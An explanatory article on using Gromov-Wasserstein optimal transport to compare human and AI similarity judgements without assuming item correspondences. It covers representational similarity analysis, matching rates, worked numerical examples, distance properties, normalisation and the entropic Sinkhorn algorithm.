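# Comparing human and AI similarity structures without known item correspondences: Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport

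## Comparing two similarity structures with and without item labels

Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching the items of one collection to those of another using only the distances between items within each collection. In the 2020s, psychologists and neuroscientists began using it to compare people with people, brains with brains, and people with AI models. Their work belongs to the wider field of representational alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines such alignment as the extent to which two or more information-processing systems agree in their internal representations. Long before this field existed, John Locke asked whether one could ever find out that two people see colours differently. Nobody can directly compare one person's experience of red with another's, but one can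 ask each person how similar red is to orange, pink and blue, and then compare the two patterns of answers.

### From judgements to a table of distances

A similarity judgement is an assessment of how alike two things are, and the simplest way to collect one is to ask for a rating. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, showed people pairs of colours and asked them to rate each pair from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). They averaged the ratings for each pair over a group of participants and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. They then gave the same task to two of OpenAI's GPT language models, writing each colour as a hex code, the six-character notation that web pages use.

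Rating every pair takes much more work as the collection grows, because *n* items make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The THINGS dataset, a large collection of object photographs, therefore relies on an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million such choices over 1,854 objects, which cover less than half a per cent of the about one billion possible triplets. To fill the gaps, they fitted a short list of numbers to each object so that the lists predicted people's choices, then computed the dissimilarity of any two objects from their lists.

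A neural network produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers, at each stage of processing a picture or word. Researchers can measure the distance between two such vectors directly, without asking for similarity ratings. Takahashi and colleagues used cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. Researchers can also choose other measures, such as Euclidean and correlation distance, both of which are offered by *THINGSvision*, a software package for extracting network activations. A language model's ratings are evidence of its behaviour, like a person's answers, whereas a network's vectors are evidence from inside the system.

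Either route ends in a dissimilarity matrix, a square table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* says how different items *i* and *j* are. Suppose a person rates four everyday items on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives these invented answers:

| | apple | peach | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **apple** | 0 | 20 | 90 | 85 |
| **peach** | 20 | 0 | 80 | 75 |
| **cat** | 90 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| **dog** | 85 | 75 | 40 | 0 |

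The diagonal is zero because nothing differs from itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper, so six numbers determine the whole matrix. The largest dissimilarities are between fruit and animals. This person also judges the peach to be slightly closer to both animals than the apple is, and the dog slightly closer to both fruits than the cat is.

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) gives the standard way to picture such a table. Each item is a point in a space with one dimension for every neuron in a brain region or every unit in a network, and the dissimilarity of two items is the distance between their points. The arrangement of the points is called the representational geometry. The table records only this arrangement, so rotating or reflecting the whole set of points changes none of its entries.

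### The pairing that RSA takes for granted

This discarding makes comparison across systems possible. A neuron in one brain has no obvious partner in another brain, let alone in a computer model, so researchers cannot subtract one activity pattern from the other. They can compare the two systems' dissimilarity matrices, because both have a row for the apple and a row for the cat. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure each system's response to each item, turn the responses into one dissimilarity matrix per system, and correlate the entries of the two matrices. Some use the Pearson correlation, while others prefer a rank correlation, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend when there is no reason to expect a linear relation between the two sets of distances.

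RSA thus removes the need to pair neurons with units, but it still requires pairing items. Correlating the apple–cat entry of one matrix with the apple–cat entry of the other assumes that the apple in the first system corresponds to the apple in the second. This assumption is easy to miss. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that studies measuring alignment typically use paired data, with the same stimuli for both systems. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, call any comparison of this kind "supervised" because the item correspondence is given in advance, whether or not any model was trained on labelled data.

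RSA's usual significance test does not check the assumption either. It shuffles the item labels of one matrix many times and tests whether the real labels give a higher correlation than most of the shuffled ones. A significant result means that the assumed pairing fits better than a random one, but some other pairing may fit better still.

### Estimating the pairing instead

Unsupervised alignment infers the correspondence between items instead of assuming it. The researcher gives the algorithm two dissimilarity matrices without item labels, and the algorithm looks for the matching between their items that makes the distances in one matrix agree best with those in the other. The researcher then uses the labels to check whether the algorithm matched each item to its counterpart, such as apple to apple.

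Hiding the labels is useful even when they are known, because the same item can relate differently to the others in each structure. In the colour study, the person and the language model received the same 93 colours, but a given colour did not necessarily have the same place among the others for both. Takeda and colleagues give the example of two brains, where red in brain A might have the relations that blue has in brain B. RSA does not consider this possibility, because it matches red with red from the start. If the distances alone recover the right colour, its position in one structure was distinctive enough to identify it in the other, which is a much stricter requirement than a high correlation.

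Takeda and colleagues distinguish four results that such an alignment can give, all of them compatible with a high correlation:

- In the same one-to-one mapping, every item goes to its namesake.
- In a partly different one-to-one mapping, some items do and others trade places. The apple may go to the peach while the cat still goes to the cat.
- In a group-to-group mapping, fruit goes to fruit and animals to animals, but nothing ties the apple to the apple in particular.
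- In a consistently shifted mapping, each item has a definite partner and it is systematically the wrong one: apple goes to peach, cat to dog. Structures with a simple symmetry, such as a circle of hues, are prone to this.

The four-item example shows why the correlation can't distinguish these results. The table compares the invented person with four invented models, one for each result.

| | Person | Same mapping | Partly different | Group-to-group | Shifted |
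|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple–peach | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| cat–dog | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| apple–cat | 90 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| apple–dog | 85 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| peach–cat | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| peach–dog | 75 | 60 | 85 | 80 | 90 |
| **Pearson correlation with the person** | | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| **Best partner for the person's apple** | | apple | peach | apple or peach | peach |
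| **Best partner for the person's cat** | | cat | cat | cat or dog | dog |

All four correlations fall between 0.94 and 0.96, and the model with no item-level detail between the two groups has the highest. The gap between fruit and animals largely determines these correlations, since distances are at most 50 within a group and at least 60 between groups. Any model with that division will correlate strongly with the person, regardless of the smaller differences.

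Exchanging the words "apple" and "peach" in the partly different model's column makes every entry identical to the person's and raises the correlation from 0.95 to exactly 1. RSA doesn't test this exchange because it evaluates only one pairing. The model with the same mapping also scores 0.95, but no relabelling improves its fit. Its four distances between fruit and animals are in the same order as the person's but are too spread out, running from 60 to 100 instead of 75 to 90. A rank correlation would change both scores and, in an example this small, make them differ more. But it would still be a single number for one fixed pairing, and it could fall either because the distances are distorted or because two items are swapped.

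The same ambiguity arises with real collections. Kawakita and colleagues point out that a correlation can be as high as 0.9 even when there is no item-level correspondence at all, and Takahashi and colleagues open their object study with a diagram of two models that RSA rates about equally, although one preserves only the categories. RSA is still reasonable when a researcher has good grounds for the pairing and wants to know how strongly two structures resemble each other, and Takeda and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to rank their method above it. But the correlation does not show which item corresponds to which.

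One could find the best pairing of four items by trying all 24 possibilities, but for 93 colours the number of pairings has 145 digits, so a more efficient search is needed. Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport also relaxes the problem by allowing an item to be split among several partners. Its output is a transport plan, a table Γ of non-negative weights in which Γ<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of item *i* in the first structure that goes to item *j* in the second. The best plan minimises the mismatch between the two sets of distances.

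### Scoring the result

Once a plan exists, the usual score is the matching rate, the share of items whose largest weight goes to the same item in the other structure. For *n* items,

$$
\text{matching rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i,
\qquad
m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\max_j \Gamma_{ij}=i\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Here arg max<sub>j</sub> Γ<sub>ij</sub> is the column in which row *i* has its largest weight. The formula assumes that both matrices list the items in the same order, so that a correct match lies on the diagonal of Γ. This ordering uses the item labels again.

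Each of four items normally carries a quarter of the total weight. If the apple's row has 0.15 for apple, 0.08 for peach and 0.01 for each animal, dividing by 0.25 gives 60%, 32%, 4% and 4%, which can be read as probabilities of correspondence. The apple counts as a match because the score depends only on which weight is largest. It would count equally at 99%, or at 34% with the other three items at 22% each.

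In the invented example, the model with the same mapping scores 100%, the partly different one 50% and the shifted one 0%. The group-to-group model has no stable score, because the apple fits the model's apple and peach equally well and is matched to one of them by chance. For cases like this, Takeda and colleagues and Takahashi and colleagues both add a category matching rate, which accepts any partner from the correct category. The group-to-group and shifted models would both score 100% on this measure, so telling them apart requires looking at the transport plan itself.

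The simplest chance level for matching *n* items is 1/*n*. If each item's largest weight fell on a random column, it would have one chance in *n* of being right, so a random plan matches one item correctly on average, whatever the size of the collection. Chance is therefore 25% for four items, 1.08% for the 93 colours, 0.85% for the 118 photographs that Takeda and colleagues used with mice, and about 0.05% for the 1,854 THINGS objects. A rate of 10% may be worthless in a small collection but remarkable in a large one. The 1/*n* level applies only to a single plan. If a researcher runs the search hundreds of times and reports the highest rate, that rate will tend to exceed 1/*n* by luck, so Takahashi and colleagues simulated that selection separately to get a fair baseline.

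### Origins of the method

The mathematics comes from the study of shapes. *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching* (Mémoli, 2011) compares objects such as proteins or three-dimensional computer models, regardless of their pose, by describing each object through the distances between its own points, with a weight on every point. The older Gromov–Hausdorff distance served the same purpose but was very hard to compute. *Gromov-Wasserstein Averaging of Kernel and Distance Matrices* (Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon, 2016) introduced a fast iterative algorithm by adding an entropy term that favours spread-out transport plans. For squared differences, this algorithm coincides with the "softassign" matching procedures of the 1990s. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) matched the vocabularies of different languages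 using only the distances between words within each language, without any translated text, and translated words about as well as the best unsupervised systems of the time. Masafumi Oizumi's group at the University of Tokyo did much to bring the method into psychology and neuroscience. The group applied it to colour judgements from different people, then to people and GPT models, and by 2025 to brain recordings and vision networks. It also distributes the software GWTune, which several studies in this area use, with a methodological guide, *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*.

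## What the Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures

Optimal transport studies how to move a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Suppose sand must be moved from several heaps to several holes, and carrying one unit from heap *i* to hole *k* costs C<sub>ik</sub>. A transport plan Γ lists the amount Γ<sub>ik</sub> that goes from each heap to each hole, and the best plan minimizes the total cost, which is the sum of C<sub>ik</sub>Γ<sub>ik</sub> over all heaps and holes. When the heaps and holes are points in the same space, C is usually the distance between them or a power of it, and the smallest total gives the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements.

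Two similarity structures do not supply such a table of costs, because no measurement gives the distance from a person's red to GPT-4's red. Ordinary transport needs a cost between the two sets, which cannot be computed without a shared space, as Peyré (2025) points out in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. Using the same number of coordinates for both sets does not help if the axes point in different directions, because ordinary transport is sensitive to rotations, as Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026) note in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*.

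Ordinary optimal transport can mismatch items even when one set is just a mirror image of the other on a line. Put items A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 3, and their mirror images a, b and c at 3, 2 and 0. Ordinary optimal transport moves the items as little as possible, so it matches A to c, B to b and C to a, and gets two of the three wrong. The distances within each set identify the correct matches, because AB and ab are both 1, BC and bc are both 2, and AC and ac are both 3.

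### The objective and its constraints

The Gromov-Wasserstein approach therefore compares distances with distances. Kawakita and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised in the form that most applied papers use:

$$
\mathrm{GWD}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}
$$

Here *i* and *j* are items of the first structure, with dissimilarity matrix D, *k* and *l* are items of the second, with matrix D′, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> is again the weight that goes from *i* to *k*. The squared bracket measures how much assigning *i* to *k* and *j* to *l* distorts the distance between *i* and *j*. The product of the two weights determines how much this distortion counts, and it is zero if the plan does not use one of the assignments. A plan's total distortion is low when it sends close pairs of items to close pairs and distant pairs to distant pairs.

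With *n* items in the first structure and *m* in the second, all equally weighted, the plan has to satisfy

$$
\Gamma_{ik}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k}\Gamma_{ik}=\frac1n,\qquad \sum_{i}\Gamma_{ik}=\frac1m .
$$

The row sums ensure that every item sends out its whole weight, and the column sums ensure that every item on the other side receives its full share. Without the column sums, a plan could assign the whole weight of several items to one target. The drawback is that an item with no good counterpart must still be matched, and it takes up capacity that another item may need. Mémoli also allows unequal weights for data in which some points matter more than others, but comparisons of people and models normally weight all items equally.

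Since the weights add up to 1, Peyré interprets the objective as an expected value. If we draw two matched pairs (*i*, *k*) and (*j*, *l*) independently, with probabilities Γ<sub>ik</sub> and Γ<sub>jl</sub>, the objective is the average squared difference between the *i*-to-*j* distance and the *k*-to-*l* distance. The GWD is this average under the plan that minimizes it.

### Three items, worked in full

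Suppose a person's distances are 0.2 for AB, 0.7 for AC and 1.0 for BC, and a model's are 0.3 for ab, 0.8 for ac and 1.0 for bc. Each item has weight 1/3. A one-to-one matching puts 1/3 in three cells of Γ and zero in the rest, so every product of weights that counts is 1/9. Comparing an item with itself adds nothing, because both distances are zero. Each pair of different items appears twice in the sum, once as (A, B) and once as (B, A), so the cost is 2/9 of the sum of three squared differences. For the correct matching,

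$$
\tfrac{2}{9}\left[(0.2-0.3)^2+(0.7-0.8)^2+(1.0-1.0)^2\right]=\tfrac{2}{9}\times 0.02=0.0044 .
$$

The table gives the squared differences and the cost for all six matchings.

| A, B, C go to | AB | AC | BC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (correct) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.0044 |
| b, a, c (A and B swapped) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0311 |
| a, c, b | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.1156 |
| b, c, a | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.1867 |
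| c, a, b | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.2089 |
| c, b, a | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.2533 |

The correct matching has the smallest mismatch between distances. Swapping A and B makes the mismatch seven times as large, but this is the best wrong matching because the short distance AB stays matched to the short distance ab.

A plan can also split items. The fully spread plan, with 1/9 in every cell, gives a sum of 0.3304, which is more than the worst of the six matchings. Nearly three quarters of this, 0.2415, comes from the splitting itself. If A goes partly to a and partly to b, the sum includes a term comparing A's distance to itself, which is 0, with the distance between a and b, which is 0.3. Smaller splits also increase the sum. Dividing A and B evenly between a and b, with all of C going to c, gives 0.0311, exactly the same as matching A to b and B to a.

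No uneven split can give a value below 0.0044, because one of Mémoli's lower bounds applies to every plan. The bound is calculated by sorting all the distances in each structure and comparing them rank by rank. Here that means comparing 0.2 with 0.3, 0.7 with 0.8 and 1.0 with 1.0, which again gives 0.0044. The correct matching reaches this bound, so 0.0044 is the GWD of these two structures.

### Ties caused by symmetry

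When A and B swap partners, only the distances to C are compared differently. Subtracting the cost of the correct matching from the cost of the swap leaves

$$
\tfrac{4}{9}\,(BC-AC)\,(bc-ac)=\tfrac{4}{9}\times 0.3\times 0.2=0.0267 .
$$

The first bracket is how much farther C lies from B than from A for the person, and the second is the same difference for the model. If AC and BC are both 0.7, and ac and bc are both 0.8, both brackets become zero. All three squared differences are then 0.01 for both the correct matching and the swap, so the GWD objective is 0.0067 for each of them, compared with 0.1178 for each of the other four matchings. The distances still distinguish C from the other two items, but they no longer distinguish A from B. The matching rate will be 100% or 33% depending on which of the two plans the search returns, although the structures and the GWD are the same in both cases.

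The two plans tie if either bracket is zero, so the person's clear judgment that C is nearer to A doesn't help if the model places C equally far from both. If the brackets have opposite signs, because the model places C nearer to b, the swap has the lower objective value and the minimum gives the wrong labels. Exact ties are rare in averaged ratings, but near-ties can cause similar errors. With gaps of 0.05 in both structures, the correct plan's objective value is only 0.0011 lower than the swap's, and a little noise in the ratings could reverse that.

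Larger symmetric structures have many more ties. A ring of twelve equally spaced hues has twelve rotations and twelve reflections, so 24 matchings between the ring and a copy of itself preserve every distance exactly. Seventeen of them pair no hue with itself.

### One-to-one plans and the quadratic assignment problem

If splitting is forbidden, a plan is a permutation σ, which sends item *i* to item σ(*i*). Multiplying out the square gives its cost as

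$$
\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}^2+\sum_{i,j}D'^{\,2}_{ij}-2\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}\,D'_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\right].
$$

The first two sums are the same for every permutation, since relabelling only rearranges the entries of D′. The best matching is therefore the one that makes the last sum largest. Finding it is a quadratic assignment problem, which *On the existence of Monge maps for the Gromov-Wasserstein problem* (2022) traces to Koopmans and Beckmann in 1957. In the classic form, a planner assigns factories to sites, and each pair of factories adds a cost equal to the traffic between them times the distance between their sites. Whether a site is good for one factory depends on where all the others go, so the planner cannot assign them one at a time.

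The expansion also connects the method to representational similarity analysis (RSA). The Pearson correlation between two dissimilarity matrices depends on the pairing only through the last sum in the expansion, so the one-to-one plan with the lowest cost is the pairing that RSA would score highest using Pearson correlation. In the three-item example, the correlations for the six rows of the table are 0.995, 0.789, 0.137, −0.412, −0.583 and −0.926, falling as the cost rises. The equivalence does not hold for rank correlations.

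Quadratic assignment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items. Whether the problem remains this hard when plans may split items is less clear than much of the literature suggests. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, call the Gromov-Wasserstein problem NP-hard for arbitrary inputs. Rioux, Goldfeld and Kato (2023), in *Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, describe exact computation as a quadratic assignment problem and hence NP-complete, and Houry and colleagues argue similarly. Peyré's 2025 book is more careful, equating the two problems only when plans are permutations. For splittable plans between finite metric spaces, it reports neither a proof of NP-hardness nor an exact polynomial-time algorithm. This is consistent with the 2018 statement, which also covers input matrices that don't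 obey the rules for distances. Either way, someone aligning 93 colours has no known method that is both fast and guaranteed to find the best plan in general.

Allowing splits still helps because, as Mémoli notes, weights can vary continuously, whereas yes-or-no correspondences are combinatorial. A computer can therefore improve a plan by small adjustments instead of jumping between permutations. The objective remains non-convex, however, so these adjustments can end at a plan that is not the best.

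### In what sense it is a distance

Mémoli proved that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two structures is zero exactly when some one-to-one matching preserves every distance and every weight. A difference in weights alone can therefore make it positive. For example, suppose each structure has two points one unit apart, with weights 1/2 and 1/2 in the first and 1/4 and 3/4 in the second. The distances agree, but the formula above gives 0.375 because one point in the first structure has to split its weight equally between the two points in the second.

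Having the same collection of distances is not sufficient either. Mémoli gives the example of six points on a line at 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17, and six more at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17. Both sets contain the same fifteen distances, every whole number from 1 to 13 together with 16 and 17, so their distance histograms are identical. But no matching of the points preserves all the distances at once, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is positive.

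The theorem assumes true metrics, in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Human ratings can break this rule. In the three-item example, the person's direct distance from B to C is 1.0, but the detour through A is only 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The condition for a zero Gromov-Wasserstein distance does not depend on this rule. Houry and colleagues state it for any symmetric, non-negative dissimilarities that are zero only between an item and itself. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2019) proves it for squared Euclidean distances, which also break the rule.

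The GWD can be zero for two different structures, for instance when a model rates two different colours as identical. *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) states that for general dissimilarities the GWD still has the properties of a metric, but only up to "weak isomorphism", a looser kind of sameness defined through a third structure. *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) adds that two structures with a GWD of zero may not be strictly isomorphic. If two colours have dissimilarity zero and identical distances to everything else, they behave like a single colour of double weight, so the GWD between a structure with the two colours and one with the single colour is zero. The entropy term that makes the problem easier to compute weakens the metric property further, because the distance from a structure to itself is then no longer zero.

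Rotating, reflecting or shifting a set of points does not change the Euclidean distances between them, so it does not change the GWD either. *On a linear Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2021) contrasts this with the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which changes when one of the objects moves or turns. The invariance is useful for neural networks because the directions of their axes have no agreed meaning. Which transformations leave the GWD unchanged depends on the chosen dissimilarity. Cosine distance, for example, ignores rotations, reflections and the lengths of the vectors, but it changes if all the vectors shift by the same amount. A colour structure and its mirror image have a GWD of zero, so the GWD could not detect a genuine reversal between two observers if it preserved every distance.

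Papers define the Gromov-Wasserstein distance in different ways. With squared differences, Mémoli's version is half the square root of the formula above. Peyré takes the root but leaves out the half. Applied papers usually take no root and call the result GWD. For the three-item example, these definitions give 0.0333, 0.0667 and 0.0044 respectively. The same plan is optimal under all of them, but only the rooted versions satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, if three structures each have two items, spaced 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 apart respectively, the applied GWD is 0.08 from the first to the second and 0.08 from the second to the third, but 0.32 from the first to the third, twice the sum of the other two. Anyone comparing several models by GWD should therefore not add or subtract the values as if they were lengths.

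### Scale, and two ways of removing it

Suppose the model had given its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, so that its three distances were 30, 80 and 100 while the person's remained 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. The correct matching would have a cost of 3,772.8 and the swap a cost of 3,775.5. Almost none of either cost depends on which items are matched. Another of Mémoli's bounds compares the typical size of the distances in each structure, measured by the root mean square, and here it shows that every plan has a cost of at least 3,772.5.

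The correct matching still has the lowest cost, however. In general, multiplying one matrix by a positive constant changes the GWD but not the plan that minimises it. The expansion used for permutations also shows this for splitting plans, because its first two sums depend only on the items' weights. Without normalisation, though, the GWD between people and one model cannot be compared with the GWD between people and another, and an entropy term of a given strength has far more influence on costs near 0.01 than on costs near 3,000.

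The 0-to-1 rescaling from the colour study also appears in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, which aligns people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions. Since the smallest entry is the zero on the diagonal, rescaling divides every entry by the largest dissimilarity. This keeps the ratios between distances but discards their absolute size, so a model with small dissimilarities between all colours can end up with the same matrix as one with large dissimilarities. The scale also depends on a single pair, the most dissimilar one. If the model's distance for bc were 2.0 instead of 1.0, rescaling would turn its three distances into 0.15, 0.40 and 1.00, and the GWD would rise from 0.0044 to 0.0206.

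Histogram matching goes further by giving both matrices the same distribution of values. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) used it in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, which compares people's emotional responses to videos with the responses that AI models predicted. To remove differences of scale and bias before the alignment, they sorted the entries above the diagonal of each matrix and replaced every value in the second with the value of the same rank in the first. The procedure needs no labels because it matches values only by rank, regardless of which pair of videos they came from.

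In the three-item example, histogram matching changes the model's distances from 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. The two matrices become identical, so the GWD falls to zero. In general, histogram matching removes the part of the GWD that comes from a mismatch between the sorted lists of distances, which no transport plan could reduce. The rest depends only on how the distances are arranged among the items.

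Histogram matching preserves only the rank order of the replaced matrix's entries. Suppose a model puts its items into a few tight clusters, while people see a smooth gradation. The model's distances would pile up around two values, one very small and one very large, and histogram matching would spread them out to look like the human distances. Sorting also has to put equal entries in some order, so they receive unequal values. Unlike multiplication by a constant, histogram matching stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, so with four or more items it can also change which plan is optimal.

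The choice of dissimilarity can distort the scale in a similar way before any normalisation. Squaring Euclidean distances widens the gap between 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.19 and narrows the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.03. Houry and colleagues find that preserving squared distances favours long-range structure and makes the alignment sensitive to outliers.

After distances are rescaled to the 0–1 range, the GWD is zero only if the ratio between any two distances is the same in both structures. After histogram matching, the same rank order is enough. Because the colour and emotion studies prepared their matrices in these different ways, their GWDs are not directly comparable.

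## How a transport plan is computed

The transport plan appears twice in the Gromov-Wasserstein objective, so the cost of sending one item to a given partner depends on where the plan sends all the others. The 2016 algorithm of Peyré and colleagues avoids this circularity by solving a series of ordinary transport problems, each with costs computed from the previous plan. It minimises the objective with an added entropy term:

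$$
\min_{\Gamma}\;\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}\;+\;\varepsilon\sum_{i,k}\Gamma_{ik}\log\Gamma_{ik}
$$

The second sum is smallest when every cell of the plan holds the same weight, so a larger ε favours a more even plan. The constraints on the row and column sums stay the same. Below, p and q are the lists of item weights in the two structures. Every entry of p is 1/*n*, and every entry of q is 1/*m*.

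### The steps of one update

1. Take the current plan Γ. In the first update this is a starting plan, for example the uniform plan, which has the same weight in every cell.
2. Compute the cost matrix that this plan implies:
$$C_{ik}=2\sum_{j,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{jl}$$
3. Find the plan that minimises the total of these costs plus the entropy term. This is an ordinary entropic transport problem.
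4. Replace Γ with the new plan. Stop if it has hardly changed, and otherwise return to step 2.

The entry C<sub>ik</sub> measures how badly sending *i* to *k* would fit with the current destinations of all the other items. The factor 2 is there because Γ appears twice in the objective. Some versions of the algorithm leave it out, so a given ε in those versions has the same effect as 2ε here.

The third step is much easier than the original problem, because it has exactly one solution and the form of that solution is known:

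$$
\Gamma_{ik}=a_i\,K_{ik}\,b_k,\qquad K_{ik}=e^{-C_{ik}/\varepsilon}
$$

Low costs give large entries of K and high costs give small ones. The positive numbers a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> rescale the rows and columns so that they have the right sums. Sinkhorn scaling finds these numbers by alternating two corrections, in which the division is entry by entry:

$$
a\leftarrow \frac{p}{Kb},\qquad b\leftarrow\frac{q}{K^{\top}a}
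$$

In words, the first correction multiplies each row by whatever gives it the right sum. This disturbs the column sums, so the second correction does the same for the columns, which disturbs the rows again, but less. Take two items on each side, so that every row and column must sum to 0.5, and let K have the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4):

| | First row | Second row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
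| K | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.400 | 1.300, 0.500 |
| After scaling the rows | 0.450, 0.050 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.700, 0.300 |
| After scaling the columns | 0.321, 0.083 | 0.179, 0.417 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| After many repetitions | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.375 | 0.500, 0.500 |

After the first pass the row sums are 0.405 and 0.595, and further passes bring both to 0.5. The scaling never changes the product of the two diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two, which is 9 in every line of the table. The scaling also cancels any constant added to all the costs in one row or column, so the final plan depends only on the part of the cost that is specific to the pairing of *i* with *k*.

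### Reducing the work from n⁴ to n³

Computed directly, the cost matrix is by far the most expensive part of an update. With *n* items on each side it has *n*² entries, and each entry is a sum of *n*² terms. That makes *n*⁴ terms, or about 75 million for 93 colours and 1.2 × 10¹³ for the 1,854 THINGS objects. Peyré and colleagues avoid most of this work by multiplying out the square:

$$
C_{ik}=2\sum_j D_{ij}^2\,p_j+2\sum_l D'^{\,2}_{kl}\,q_l-4\,(D\,\Gamma\,D'^{\top})_{ik}
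$$

The first two sums do not involve the plan, so the computer calculates them only once. The last term requires two matrix products, first D times Γ and then the result times D′. Each product takes *n*³ multiplications, about 0.8 million for the colours and 6.4 × 10⁹ for the objects. The shortcut works only for the squared difference and some other measures of mismatch.

The Python library POT computes the cost matrices this way in *gromov.py*, by Vautier, Courty and colleagues. Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)* relies on POT for the optimisation, so studies that use GWTune benefit from the same shortcut. GWTune can run on an ordinary processor, but its developers recommend a graphics processor for large numbers of items. The figures above are for a single update, and each run needs many updates.

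### What the uniform start can detect

The expanded formula also shows what happens in the first update from the uniform plan. That plan is Γ = pqᵀ, so the only term that depends on the pairing becomes

$$
D\,(pq^{\top})\,D'^{\top}=(Dp)(D'q)^{\top}.
$$

The *i*-th entry of Dp is the average distance from item *i* to all items in its structure, including the zero distance to itself. The first update therefore uses only this average for each item and ignores which items are near it and which are far. It tends to match items with a large average distance in one structure to items with a large average distance in the other.

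In the three-item example from the previous section, A, B and C have average distances of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.57, and a, b and c have 0.37, 0.43 and 0.60. The order is the same in both structures, so the first update moves in the right direction. With ε = 0.1 it gives these shares of each item's weight:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| **B** | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| **C** | 16% | 26% | 58% |

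After the first update, the plan is no longer uniform, so individual distances begin to affect it. But if the colour that is most isolated for people had only average isolation for a model, the first update would push the plan towards a wrong match, which later updates would have to undo.

If the items form a regular circle, the algorithm never leaves the uniform plan it starts from. Every item has the same average distance to the others, so the product of averages gives no information about which items match. The scaling then returns the uniform plan, so the second update starts where the first did and the algorithm stops. This happens at every value of ε. It also happens when only one structure is regular, because the remaining differences are then between whole rows or whole columns, which the scaling cancels.

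When the algorithm compares the ring of twelve hues from the previous section with its copy, with distance measured in steps around the ring and the largest distance set to 1, it stops at the uniform plan. The mismatch there is 0.18, although 24 matchings would bring it to zero. Human colour judgements are never perfectly regular, so with them the algorithm would move a little away from the uniform plan, but small chance differences in the average distances would determine the direction. Starting from random plans avoids this particular problem.

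### What ε does

A larger ε makes the plan spread each item's mass more evenly across possible matches. The next table shows how item A's row in the three-item example changes until the updates settle, for one run that starts from the uniform plan and another that starts from the wrong plan that swaps A and B.

| ε | A's shares for a, b and c, from the uniform start | The same, from the swapped plan |
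|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.5%, 33.4%, 33.1% | 33.5%, 33.4%, 33.1% |
| 0.1 | 66%, 34%, 0% | 66%, 34%, 0% |
| 0.02 | 99.7%, 0.3%, 0% | 99.7%, 0.3%, 0% |
| 0.005 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

At ε = 10, the result gives almost no information about A. At 0.1, the plan puts most of the weight on the right partner but a third on the wrong one. The matching rate is 100% at both 0.1 and 0.02.

The last row shows how the search gets stuck when ε is small. Each update calculates costs as if the other items stayed where the current plan puts them. As long as B is matched to a, the lowest-cost plan keeps A matched to b, even though swapping both back would reduce the mismatch. At ε = 0.02, the entropy term still moves some weight to the correct partners. This changes the costs in the next update, so more weight moves, and the swap disappears within a few updates. When ε is below about 0.011, too little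 weight moves for this to happen.

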